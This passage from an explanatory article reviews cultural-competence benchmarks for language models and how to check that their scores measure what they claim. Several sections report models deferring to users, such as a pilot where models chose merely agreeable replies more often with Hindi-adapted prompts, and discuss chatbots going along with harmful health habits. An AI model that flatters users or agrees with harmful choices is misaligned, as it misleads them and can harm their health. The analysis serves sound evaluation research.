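GPT-4o showed the most knowledge of customs, but even the small Llama 3.1 8B detected more problems than GPT-4o did. All these models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the gap between knowledge and detection may have narrowed since.

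Some of the objections that models raise may reflect general caution rather than cultural knowledge. Llama 3 70B rejected chrysanthemums for a Dutch patient because Chinese people associate them with death. The flowers also suggest mourning in the Netherlands, so the model was right for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues count this as cultural awareness. Every scenario contains a bad proposal, so a model that objected to nearly every gift would score well. Adding scenarios in which the flowers are appropriate would reveal such a model.

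The behaviour score is closer to the human definition of competence than most AI tests are, because it measures both whether the character achieved its goal (effectiveness) and whether it respected other people's culture (appropriateness). But Wu and colleagues define the middle scores in two opposite ways. In the main text, a model gets 2 if it respects the culture but misses its goal, and 1 if it reaches the goal but disregards the culture. The instructions to the LLM judge reverse these two scores.

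The difference between the two definitions matters because GPT-4.1 scored 3 in 57.7% of conversations, 1 in 42.0%, and hardly ever 0 or 2. Under the main text's definition, it nearly always reached its goal but disregarded the culture in about two out of five conversations, whereas under the judge's definition it often missed its goal but almost never disregarded the culture. The first interpretation is more plausible because goals such as "decide what flowers to bring" are easy to reach, but the judge used the second definition to score the conversations.

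In three of the five sample conversations printed in the paper, the value the model has to respect also belongs only to the country of the character it is playing. For example, one model plays an Egyptian, and the value is that Egyptians have no confidence in the press. Sharing that opinion would be conforming to the character's own culture, whereas behavioural CQ is about adjusting to someone else's. Some of the values are also prejudices, such as not wanting homosexuals or people with AIDS as neighbours. Full marks require behaviour in "full alignment" with the value, so SocialCC has no way to give credit for Acceptance in Bennett's sense, which doesn't require sharing the view.

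### Choosing a reply and writing one

People in different countries may want to convey the same message in different tones. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai et al., 2025) tests whether models know which tone fits. Its 48 short exchanges combine six situations, such as giving criticism or offering food, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee. Each exchange has an opening line and five possible replies that differ along a single scale. When a child says the pie smells good, the grandparent's replies range from "You must take a slice of it right now!" to "You may have a slice if you'd like."

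Three people from each of eight countries picked the reply that best suited the culture they grew up in. The researchers then calculated an accepted range for each country:

accepted range = *μ* ± 0.674*σ*

Here *μ* is the average of the three choices and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of how far apart they are. If the choices followed a bell curve, this range would cover the middle half of the curve. A model's choice counts as correct if it falls within the range after rounding.

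Allowing for several good answers is sensible, but three people are too few for this formula. Suppose they choose replies 1, 3 and 5. The accepted range is then about 2 to 4, which includes two replies nobody chose (2 and 4) and excludes two that people did choose (1 and 5).

The five models tested, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 64% for both the United States and the Netherlands and 49% for India. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. That may be true, but each exchange counts for two percentage points, and the chance of guessing right depends on how much the three raters disagreed. A random pick is right 60% of the time if they choose 1, 2 and 3, but only 20% of the time if they all choose 3. A country whose raters agreed more would therefore look harder for the models.

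Choosing one of five replies is also much easier than writing one. The model can tell from the options that the grandparent's insistence is what matters, and the options supply all the wording. A model writing its own reply has to realise that insistence matters, decide how much insistence is right, and leave out anything that would spoil the effect, such as a paragraph about portion sizes. A model could therefore pick the right option every time and still use the same cheerful American tone with everyone when it writes its own replies.

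The prompt names the country and the model answers with only a number, so the model receives no new cues and has nothing to revise. The test measures knowledge of conversational style, which is necessary but not sufficient for adaptation. Evaluators could reuse the exchanges by having models write the missing line and asking people from each country to rate it on the scale.

### CCBench and its personas

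People from the same country may follow some of its customs and reject others. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell which customs a particular user follows when giving health advice. They took norms from profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and linked each norm to one or more values. They then created ten personas per culture, choosing at random which values each persona holds.

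A value counts as +1 if the persona holds it and −1 otherwise, and the average decides what happens to the norm:

*μ*(norm) = average of the persona's scores on the values behind it

The persona follows the norm if *μ* is above 0, avoids it if *μ* is below 0, and is neutral if *μ* is 0. For example, the Afghan norm of eating halal food depends only on religious adherence, while the norm of leaving decisions to a male relative depends on religious adherence and family duty. A persona who is religious but has no strong sense of family duty therefore eats halal food and is neutral about leaving decisions to a male relative, since *μ* = (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for that norm.

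This is much better than treating everyone from Afghanistan alike, though the personas are still more consistent than real people. Fasting during Ramadan also depends only on religious adherence, so no Afghan persona can eat halal without fasting, as many real people do.

Each persona has 18 past conversations with an AI assistant, 15 on everyday subjects and three on health or lifestyle. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept indirect cues such as "Namaste". Personas mention their practices directly, such as following the advice of elders, but show their communication habits only through their style, such as repeatedly writing "yes" to mean "I'm listening".

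The tested model reads this history and then answers a health question that a real person posted on an internet forum. Pairing the 52 questions with the 60 personas gives 3,120 cases per model. Every answer is marked against a checklist with one recommendation for each norm that the persona follows or avoids. For someone who fasts, the checklist might include taking medicine after sunset.

CCBench scores only one answer per case, and the cues come from earlier conversations. It doesn't test whether a model can revise its advice when the user objects, an ability that is part of the competence level in Nejadgholi and colleagues' taxonomy. But chatbots increasingly remember past conversations, so it is realistic to expect them to use old cues well.

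### The follow rate, the avoid rate and their harmonic mean

The follow rate is the share of recommendations the model meets for norms the persona follows. The avoid rate is the same share for norms the persona avoids. Varadarajan and colleagues combine the two in a Cultural Competence Score, which is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × follow × avoid / (follow + avoid)

With the conversation history, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.065 and an avoid rate of 0.517:

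2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517) = 0.0672 / 0.582 ≈ 0.115

The ordinary average of the two rates would be 0.291, much higher than the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller rate, which is useful because a model can do well on one rate without adapting its advice. Suppose a model gives everybody the same advice, which never mentions fasting, elders or herbal remedies. It might have an avoid rate of 0.5, because the advice suits personas who reject those customs, and a follow rate of 0. The ordinary average would be 0.25, but the harmonic mean would be 0. Even a perfect avoid rate would have raised GPT-5.2's score only to 0.122.

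The researchers also tested each model with no history, with an instruction to look for cultural cues in the history step by step, and with a plain statement of the persona's norms. These are GPT-5.2's results:

| What the model received | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Printed score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.035 | 0.473 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| The question and the history | 0.065 | 0.517 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
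| The same, with the instruction | 0.103 | 0.525 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| The persona's norms, stated outright | 0.222 | 0.509 | 0.309 | 0.309 |

The printed score in the top row is wrong or comes from some other calculation. Scores in the same column are too low for all five models, while GPT-5.2's other scores match the formula. The history more than triples GPT-5.2's competence score according to the printed figures, but raises it by about three quarters with the corrected figure.

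### Why avoiding a norm is easier

All five models did far better when a persona avoided a norm than when it followed one. With the history, their follow rates ranged from 3% to 7% and their avoid rates from 38% to 52%. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute this to a "Western default". The models' ordinary advice contains few non-Western customs, so it suits people who reject those customs, and the result looks like resistance to stereotypes.

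The results without history support much of this explanation. GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 47% when it knew nothing about the persona, so it can't have been resisting a stereotype. Adding the history raised the avoid rate by only 4.4 percentage points and the follow rate by 3.0. GPT-5.2 therefore adapted very little to the history, and the large gap between the two rates already existed without it.

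The researchers also describe the default as an "inherent resistance" to non-Western norms, which goes further than the evidence. GPT-5.2 followed the norms 22.2% of the time when it was told them outright, up from 3.5%, so part of the problem is that it misses the cues. To show that the default is Western, the researchers would also need to test Western personas, since the advice might equally ignore the strong habits of a Dutch persona.

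Two models even became worse at avoiding the norms a persona rejected when told which ones they were. DeepSeek-R1's avoid rate fell from 38% with the question alone to 28% with the norms stated, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama's fell from 40% to 26%. Perhaps mentioning a custom, even as something the user doesn't do, made these models more likely to include it in their advice.

Models also adapt less to personas who follow more of their culture's norms. The researchers think that models treat such people as outliers, but simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. If a model meets about 5% of the recommendations for followed norms and 45% of those for avoided ones, its overall score must fall as the share of followed norms rises.

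The checklists may also be too strict. A Chinese persona follows nearly eight norms on average, and these can include avoiding appointments on dates with the number 4 and being reluctant to donate organs. GPT-5.2 had rated each question as relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but a sensible answer about a rash would be unlikely to cover them all. Without scores from doctors who know these communities, we can't say how far 6.5% is below the score of a good human answer.

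### Who wrote the test and who marked it

Two people checked the marking of 50 responses and agreed with each other 74% of the time. The LLM judge agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%. Varadarajan and colleagues call this moderate to high agreement and treat the score as a robust substitute for human judgment.

That seems too generous. With the history, the judge ticked about a quarter of the checklist items across the five models. Two raters who each ticked a quarter of the items at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), because both would usually leave an item unticked. The 50 responses may have contained a different mix, but agreement of 62% to 64% is weak evidence that the judge and the people were looking for the same thing.

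GPT-5.2 judged the answers, but it had also written the past conversations and the checklists, helped to select the questions, and was one of the five models tested. With the history, it came first at 0.115, just ahead of Qwen 3.5 at 0.109. This narrow lead means little, because GPT-5.2 may have found it easier to pick up cues it had written itself, or may have preferred its own style of advice. The contrast between following and avoiding is more believable because it appears in all five models.

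### Learning a norm from a partner's reactions

Travellers often learn a norm by breaking it and seeing how people react. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) puts small language models in a similar position. The small model has a goal, such as getting a favour from a Japanese business partner, and a larger model plays the partner. The partner doesn't explain the relevant norm, and grants the favour only if the small model follows it. A judge then gives the small model a reputation score of −1, 0 or 1.

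Each model went through the same situations three times. In the most successful version, it reread the conversation and its score after each session, wrote down what it thought the norm was, and received those notes the next time. This helped all six models. The best, Gemma 4 E4B, averaged 0.13 without notes and 0.34 with them on the second and third attempts. Some of that gain must come from remembering the same scene, but the notes still raised its score by 0.12 in new situations.

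The models were better at working out norms than at acting on them. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger and smaller models wrote about equally accurate notes on the norms, but the larger ones generally behaved better. All six models did best with partners from New Zealand, although their notes about New Zealand were among the least accurate. Their default behavior probably already suits New Zealanders, much as the default behavior of the models in CCBench suited personas who reject traditional customs.

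The researchers also ran a small trial with invented norms, such as showing special respect to children instead of the elderly. No model could have learned these norms from its training data. Over 15 scenarios, note-taking raised Gemma's average score from −0.42 to −0.03. That is still poor, but invented norms are a very good way to separate learning during a conversation from prior knowledge. They also put the model in much the same position as Saha and colleagues' octopus.

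The learner receives a score afterwards, which is more help than a traveller would get. In this setup, following the partner's norm is also always the right thing to do.

### When accommodating someone is the wrong thing to do

Some of the norms in CCBench conflict with good medical care. Some Chinese and Vietnamese personas stop taking prescribed medicine once they feel better. Burmese and Nepali personas may put off seeking help until their symptoms are severe. Some Afghan personas eat a lot of sugar and drink little water, which the norm links to problems with diabetes. A chatbot that went along with any of these habits could harm users.

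A checklist could handle these norms well, for example by requiring the answer to explain why stopping early is risky. But when Varadarajan and colleagues validated their scoring, they defined competence as "direct alignment with the persona's preference". By that standard, a model fails if it urges someone to keep taking the medicine. Some of the low follow rate may therefore reflect sound medical judgment, but the published averages don't show how much.

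A chatbot adapts when it changes its approach so that its advice works better for the person. If it only gives the person what a cue suggests they want, it is complying. Fang and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of culturally responsive practice, which allows changes to a treatment plan, its schedule or its goals as long as professional standards don't suffer. Moving a dose to after sunset usually meets that condition, if the drug allows it, but agreeing that the patient no longer needs the tablets usually doesn't.

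*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. A simulated user from one of ten East and Southeast Asian regions asks for practical help and gradually reveals the circumstances. The judge has a hidden list of the elements of good help, the relevant cultural taboos, and suggestions that would be unsafe or dishonest. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding and wants to bring incense. A good assistant helps him get a written list of the permitted ritual items. An assistant fails if it suggests lighting a flame despite the fire rules or bribing the manager, even if he likes the suggestion.

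Tan and colleagues report helpfulness separately from the share of "clean" conversations, meaning those without any taboo or unsafe suggestion. Among the 18 models, GPT-5.4 had the most clean conversations (91.0%) and GPT-5 mini was the most helpful (3.80 out of 5). With separate scores, readers can also identify models that usually avoid such suggestions but aren't very helpful. Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 3 Super had similar shares of clean conversations (80.1% and 80.9%), but Llama scored 2.77 for helpfulness and Nemotron 3.68. GPT-5 mini also played the user and acted as the judge, so its first place for helpfulness should be treated with some caution.

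Sometimes the cues conflict and no answer is clearly right. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests how models choose between a local norm and a personal preference, such as waiting for the host at an Indian dinner or starting while the food is hot. Mistral 7B nearly always chose the norm, even when both people preferred to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini chose the preference much more often. People also disagreed, most of all when judging situations in their own culture, so an evaluator who marked either choice as wrong would be enforcing a consensus that doesn't exist there.

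Adapting prompts to a user's culture may also make models more likely to agree with the user. In a small pilot, *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) gave four older models 50 prompts, each with two possible replies, one principled and one that simply agreed with the user. The models chose the agreeable reply 12 to 16 percentage points more often when the prompts were in Hindi and adapted to Indian life than when they were in English. One model was also given a literal Hindi translation, which raised its rate by only 2 points, or one prompt in 50. The adapted prompts may just have been harder to disagree with. Even so, a test that rewards only accommodation could rate a chatbot as culturally sensitive when it merely becomes more deferential whenever it detects a non-Western user.

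To tell adaptation from compliance, an evaluator can decide before the test which parts of the answer should change and which should not. In the example of the patient who stops taking medicine early, the advice to speak to the prescriber before stopping should stay the same for everyone, but the rest of the answer should reflect the patient's situation. The chatbot might take seriously the patient's worry that the drug is too strong, check whether a herbal remedy is safe to take with it, and suggest bringing along the daughter who helps with decisions. The evaluator can then ask the same question with a history that contains none of these cues. If both patients get the same answer, the chatbot has ignored the cues. If it tells only the first patient that stopping is fine, it has complied rather than adapted.

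## Checking that a score measures what its name says

Suppose an evaluator expands the lunch for Amina into a full test. The user mentions a custom halfway through each of 200 conversations, and the chatbot adapts its help properly in 144. The developer wants to report 72% for "behavioural cultural intelligence". Even if the count is correct, the score may not measure what that name describes.

### Four levels between an idea and a score

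The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier worried in 2001 that their colleagues paid too little attention to whether their measurements matched their concepts. They distinguished four levels, from a loose idea to a number. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version of this scheme for evaluating AI, and Dev and colleagues built Google's framework on it. The table shows behavioural CQ at each of the four levels in the invented test.

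| Level | Behavioural CQ in the invented test | What could go missing here |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people understand by the term | Varying one's words, tone, gestures and pace with people from other cultures | – |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition tied to something observable | After the user mentions a relevant custom, the chatbot changes its help to fit and still does what the user asked | Gestures and pace, and customs the user never mentions |
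| Indicators: what raters look for and how they score it | Whether the reply differs from the one in the same conversation without the cue, fits the custom, and completes the task | The raters may not know the custom |
| Scores | 144 of 200 conversations meet all three conditions | The 200 may cover only a few customs and kinds of user |

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between these levels. One of Google's sample questions has this problem. Chris leaves food on his plate at a dinner party in Brazil, and the model has to say whether this was acceptable. Dev and colleagues list the question under pragmatic proficiency, but a model can answer it by judging Chris's behaviour, without adapting its own.

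According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the test. Writing the definition down first lets people who know nothing about programming argue about it. Amina could point out, without reading the scoring code, that the definition gives no credit for asking her what she wants.

### Coverage

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines content validity as whether a task represents all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. To check this, an evaluator can list the parts of the tested concept's definition and count the test items for each. The evaluator should also check each item for anything outside that definition that could produce a right or wrong answer. The test is weaker if an important part has no items, or if many items depend on such outside factors.

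A large benchmark can fail this check. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) examines 20 cultural benchmarks and identifies six common design choices that reduce culture to surface traits or stereotypes. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) finds a different fault in NormAd-ETI, an etiquette benchmark. One version gives the model only the country where a scene is set, which isn't enough to determine the answer. The question about Chris has a similar weakness, since his hosts might not care or might know that he had been ill. A model that correctly replied "it depends" might be marked wrong.

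The scoring rule also has to match the definition. The invented test requires a reply to meet all three conditions, so a tactful but useless reply earns no partial credit.

### Agreement with other tests

Two tests of the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order, even if one uses multiple choice and the other uses conversations. Psychologists call this convergent validity. A low correlation suggests that at least one test is flawed, but it doesn't show which. The tests may also define the construct differently, in which case both could be sound.

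Ideally, the evaluator compares a new test with one that other researchers have validated. Validated tests of cultural adaptation in language models are hard to find, and agreement between two unvalidated tests is little evidence that either measures what its name says.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest evidence on how well AI benchmarks agree. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or hardly distinguished the models, and compared how the models ranked on the rest. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed, but benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias often didn't, and some of their correlations were close to zero or negative. A gender-bias test agreed more with the same benchmark's racial-bias test than with other benchmarks' gender-bias tests.

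Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn conversations and languages with non-Latin scripts, so their results provide little direct evidence about tests like the one with Amina. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026), which relates features of Japanese training texts to models' later scores, offers a small hint about cultural benchmarks. For Llama models, one combination of features had a correlation of .50 with scores on the easy version of CulturalBench and −.05 with scores on the hard version, although both contain the same questions. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

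### Separation from general ability and fluency

Scores on a cultural test should also correlate more strongly with other cultural tests than with tests of other things, such as reasoning. Psychologists call this discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. If scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no better with another mathematics benchmark than with geography trivia, nobody can justify calling them "mathematical ability" rather than general benchmark performance.

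A low score on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can reflect poor reasoning rather than bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. In Desai and colleagues' data, models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

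Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks question by question, using a standard formula from educational testing:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The researchers first gave each model a single *θ* for two benchmarks, then a separate *θ* for each benchmark, and checked which version better predicted answers they had held back. If separate abilities predict much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

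Predictions were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Modeling separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 for pairs of one knowledge test and one reasoning test. The improvement was 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests, so by this measure reasoning tests differed slightly more from each other than from knowledge tests. The method can detect larger differences, since the improvement was 0.062 when one test measured refusal of harmful requests and the other measured refusal of harmless ones.

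Cultural tests are particularly at risk of measuring fluency instead of cultural competence. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) cites the anthropologist Dell Hymes's distinction between linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's structure) and communicative competence (the ability to use it in a culturally appropriate way). A chatbot could write to the user's grandmother in faultless Korean but use the casual speech suited to a classmate. An LLM judge that favors fluent prose may miss the error.

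An evaluator can separate the effects of language and culture by varying them independently. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) does this with 79 models and 14 languages, using questions that depend on local culture and questions that don't, both in the local language and in English. If a model did badly in Amharic on both kinds of question, the likely problem would be the language, but if it did badly only on the cultural ones, it would more likely be missing cultural knowledge.

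Sorting questions into the two kinds also takes judgment. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three professional annotators judged what kind of knowledge each of 500 questions in five languages required. They gave three different answers on 23 of the questions.

### An invented table of correlations

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers check agreement and separation together, by measuring several constructs with several methods. The invented figures below show two possible results for 40 models that took four tests. The tests measured cultural adaptation and general reasoning, each by multiple choice and in judged conversations.

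| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation (choice) and adaptation (conversation) | Construct | .70 | .30 |
| Reasoning (choice) and reasoning (conversation) | Construct | .75 | .35 |
| Adaptation (choice) and reasoning (choice) | Method | .35 | .80 |
| Adaptation (conversation) and reasoning (conversation) | Method | .40 | .85 |
| Adaptation (choice) and reasoning (conversation) | Neither | .20 | .25 |
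| Adaptation (conversation) and reasoning (choice) | Neither | .25 | .30 |

Result A is a success because the two adaptation tests agree well (.70) despite their different formats, and neither is closely related to reasoning. The evaluator could still be wrong about what both tests measure, but it seems to be more than test technique.

In Result B, the two adaptation tests correlate weakly with each other (.30), while each correlates strongly with the reasoning test in its own format (.80 and .85). A high score on the conversation adaptation test would mostly show that a model does well with that kind of conversation and judge. An evaluator who ran only the two conversation tests would see the .85 correlation and might conclude that culturally skilled models are also good at reasoning.

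The test would fail in a different way if all six correlations were about .80. Format would then hardly matter, but adaptation would be indistinguishable from general ability.

Real benchmarks show some of the pattern in Result B. Desai and colleagues predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. Format had about twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other scoring, a shared judge format strongly predicted similarity, and a shared concept no longer helped predict it. This analysis covered tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, but many cultural tests also rely on LLM judges.

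### Predicting what users experience

A test may pass all these checks and still have little to do with users' experience of the chatbot. Predictive validity requires the score to predict something outside the test. For the test with Amina, an evaluator could randomly assign several hundred users to a higher-scoring or lower-scoring chatbot for a month, then record how often users had to correct it on a cultural point and whether they sent its drafts unchanged. It would count against the test if both groups made about the same number of corrections, or if a general ability score predicted the corrections equally well.

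With only two chatbots, any other difference between them could explain the result. The evaluator should also score individual conversations with the same chatbot, and check whether the low-scoring conversations are the ones in which users had to correct it.

The evaluator needs evidence from the people who receive the messages as well as from users, because a manager may be happy with an invitation that offends Amina.

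Evidence that scores predict behavior seems to be scarce for cultural tests. CC-Mediation's raters judged whether the mediator had helped, but the quarrels they read were between simulated people. Jung's study of prejudice questionnaires found that models with better scores tended to behave worse, which is a good reason not to assume that a better score predicts better behavior.

### Whether the parts belong together

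Using a single score for cultural intelligence (CQ) means assuming that its parts have something in common. Rockstuhl and Van Dyne found a general factor behind all four CQ capabilities in people, but a study of a related construct suggests that AI systems may not have one.

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on perception, cognition and interaction, in Chinese and English. In the perception tasks, the models named the emotion in a story or hidden behind a remark. In the cognition tasks, they predicted emotions, chose a suitable response to a social dilemma and rated the severity of a crisis. Both sets of tasks had an answer key. In the interaction tasks, the models replied to upset users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the replies in pairs. The researchers converted the results of these comparisons into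 Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players.

| Model | Chinese: correct answers | Chinese: interaction rating | English: correct answers | English: interaction rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 1088 (3rd of 9) | 57.4% | 1041 (7th) |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 825 (9th) | 53.8% | 949 (8th) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 1252 (1st) | 49.7% | 1080 (5th) |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 1214 (2nd) | 46.9% | 1263 (1st) |
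| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% | 996 (6th) | 39.8% | 891 (9th) |

GPT-5 ranked second on the questions with an answer key but was among the worst at interaction. When a woman said her husband had forgotten their anniversary, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a list of possible solutions. Doubao pointed out that her husband had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife.

Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in models is fragmented across perception, cognition and interaction, but their published scores support only part of this. In those scores, the rank correlation between perception and cognition across the nine models is .95 in Chinese and .87 in English, so models that rank high on one usually rank high on the other. The correlation between correct answers and interaction is about −.3 in both languages. With nine models, the true relation could be anything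 from strongly negative to moderately positive.

The split also coincides with a change of method, from an answer key to an LLM judge, which could explain much of it, as in the invented Result B. A reply of more than 300 English words or 500 Chinese characters also had to be clearly better just to draw, which would hurt a model that tends to offer menus of options. Gemini was both the judge and one of the models being judged, although its own ratings show no obvious sign of favouritism. To separate ability from method, the researchers could ask the models to choose the best of several replies to the same upset users, and to name emotions in their own words for a judge to mark.

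The cultural tests contain similar reversals. In SocialCC, for example, GPT-4o was strong on knowledge but weak at detecting problems. Both scores came from the same conversations, so a difference in format is less likely to explain the gap, though general caution may still have helped other models. These reversals justify reporting the parts separately, but they don't show how many distinct abilities there are.

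### Why factor analysis is difficult with models

Researchers studying people normally use factor analysis to determine how many abilities a test measures, but it needs many respondents who differ from one another in many ways. Hammer's later study of the IDI had thousands of respondents, while Lv's study had nine models and ten scores. With only nine models, at least two of the ten scores can be calculated exactly from the others, whatever the models are like.

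Even the 53 models in Desai's study count as fewer than 53 independent cases, because they come from 31 families and models in the same family share training data and methods. Two sizes of Llama, for example, may make the same mistake about Korean funerals because both learned it from the same web page. Desai and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single models.

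Running one model a thousand times or giving it a thousand personas doesn't help, because it adds answers without adding models. Lin warns against treating such answers as independent observations.

The choice of models also affects whether tests appear to measure the same ability. Desai's open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. The smallest will usually do worse than the largest at etiquette, algebra and spelling, so tests of all three will appear to measure one ability. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Kearns showing that simple factor models tend to pick up the size of the AI models. If an evaluator includes only the best models, the differences in their scores shrink and chance accounts for more of them, so the same tests may seem unrelated. One remedy is to remove the general dimension statistically before comparing tests. Desai and colleagues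 recommend this for future work but did not do it.

Experiments may be more useful here than more correlations, since they would not require hundreds of unrelated models. Researchers could train one model further on conversations in Korean offices and see which scores change. If its score for noticing cues rose but its score for adapting did not, the two abilities would be at least partly separate.

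### Who decides what is appropriate

Every check so far assumes that the answers have been marked correctly. In one of Lv's questions, a best man sees the groom being promiscuous at the bachelor party. The day before the wedding, the bride asks him whether he has noticed anything unusual. The answer key says he should advise her to postpone the ceremony if she has serious doubts. A model that told her to speak to the groom would be marked wrong, though plenty of sensible people in both Beijing and Boston would give that advice.

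Lv and colleagues describe these dilemmas as governed by globally recognised norms. They had psychologists and psychotherapists write and review the questions, which is reasonable for rating a crisis, but these professions have no special expertise in wedding customs. Wallach and colleagues' discussion of demeaning language is useful for cultural tests. It suggests that specialists may be better at recognising linguistic patterns, while members of the group concerned know what it is like to be demeaned. Crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training.

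Dev and colleagues warn that a narrow pool of raters may call a model fluent only because it meets the dominant culture's expectations. For example, a panel of young graduates from Mumbai could approve a condolence letter that would upset a family in rural Bihar. The evaluator should recruit raters by age, religion and region as well as nationality, and report who the raters were.

Raters from the same community will still disagree, as they did in *Whose Norms?*. The evaluator can report the split and accept either answer, or give credit for mentioning both, instead of taking a majority vote. Some norms are also disputed because they harm people. Dev and colleagues point out that rewarding every dominant norm could reinforce an oppressive status quo, and they want evaluators to state the norms explicitly so that developers can override some of them.

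LLM judges make these problems harder to see. If the judge and the tested model both learned that a good email is brief and cheerful, the judge won't mark down a brief and cheerful email to a Japanese client. Using a judge from another company helps only if that judge has different defaults. Lv's team compared several judges' ratings with those of professional counsellors before choosing Gemini, which is good practice. But agreement has to be high for each culture in the test, since a good average can hide one community where the judge nearly always disagrees with the human raters. The evaluator should also compare the agreement rate with the rate expected by chance, which is high for a checklist like the one Varadarajan and colleagues used.

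A more demanding check gives the judge pairs of replies in which local people prefer the one that departs from American habits. A judge that keeps choosing the other reply shouldn't score answers for that culture.

### The audit of SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena

A score also depends on who writes the questions. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audits two general evaluations that companies and researchers use to compare models. SimpleQA contains 4,326 factual questions, each with one short answer. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between anonymous replies. Neither claims to test cultural competence, but the audit's method of checking coverage would also work for cultural benchmarks.

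Zahra and colleagues found that 117 of SimpleQA's 128 questions about Colombia ask when a municipality was founded, and they trace these 117 to a single contributor. Most of the Colombia questions therefore test one kind of administrative record, and a count of questions by country would overstate how well SimpleQA covers Colombia. Excluding Colombia, only 5.4% of the questions concern the Global South.

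The auditors also used an automated set of rules to score every question from 0 to 2 on each of six possible cultural limitations, so a higher total is worse. Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra then scored a sample of 52 questions. In the table, human agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

| Limitation | Questions affected | Human agreement | GPT-5.6 Terra's agreement with the rules |
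|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a Western point of reference | 13.9% | .44 | 36.5% |
| Relies on English-language sources | 100% | .57 | 98.1% |
| Demands a single indisputable answer | 24.0% | .94 | – |
| Treats individuals as the main actors | 6.7% | −.24 | – |
| Leaves out the Global South or gives a colonial view of it | 7.9% | −.40 | 88.5% |
| Excludes oral or community knowledge | 12.9% | .76 | 25.0% |

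The human raters agreed well only on the single answer and on oral knowledge. The agreement scores reflect their ratings after they had discussed their disagreements, so the negative scores are especially worrying. Zahra and colleagues accept that the two limitations with negative scores need further work.

They also say that GPT-5.6 Terra's high agreement with the rules confirms that automated scoring is reliable for English sources and the Global South. But the rules scored every question 1 for English sources, so a program that always answered 1 would have agreed 100% of the time. For the Global South, a program that always answered 0 would match the rules on 92.1% of the full dataset, a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Terra's on the sample. On Western reference points and oral knowledge, where scoring takes more interpretation, the model's scores mostly differed from those the rules gave.

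The summary of the audit says that every SimpleQA question "requires" verification in English, but on the auditors' own scale, a score of 1 means that sources are mainly English but alternatives exist. The category for English sources also accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point difference between SimpleQA, which averages 1.78, and the 50 questions the auditors wrote, which average 0.64. The other five categories together account for the remaining 0.14.

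For Chatbot Arena, the auditors took 600 conversations from a public collection. Of these, 76.3% were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each, so the votes contain hardly any evidence about how well models write in Hindi. The language counts don't show that the voters were mostly Western, because some of the English speakers may live in Lagos or Delhi. The collection is also several years old.

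The rubric is most useful as a list of questions to discuss before publishing a test. Its total score is much less reliable than the plain count that revealed the Colombian towns.

### Wording the result

The developer in the invented example could now write "Our chatbot has high cultural intelligence". *A Shared Standard* suggests a better form, in which a measurement states the amount of a concept in particular instances from a particular population. Applied to the 200 conversations, it gives:

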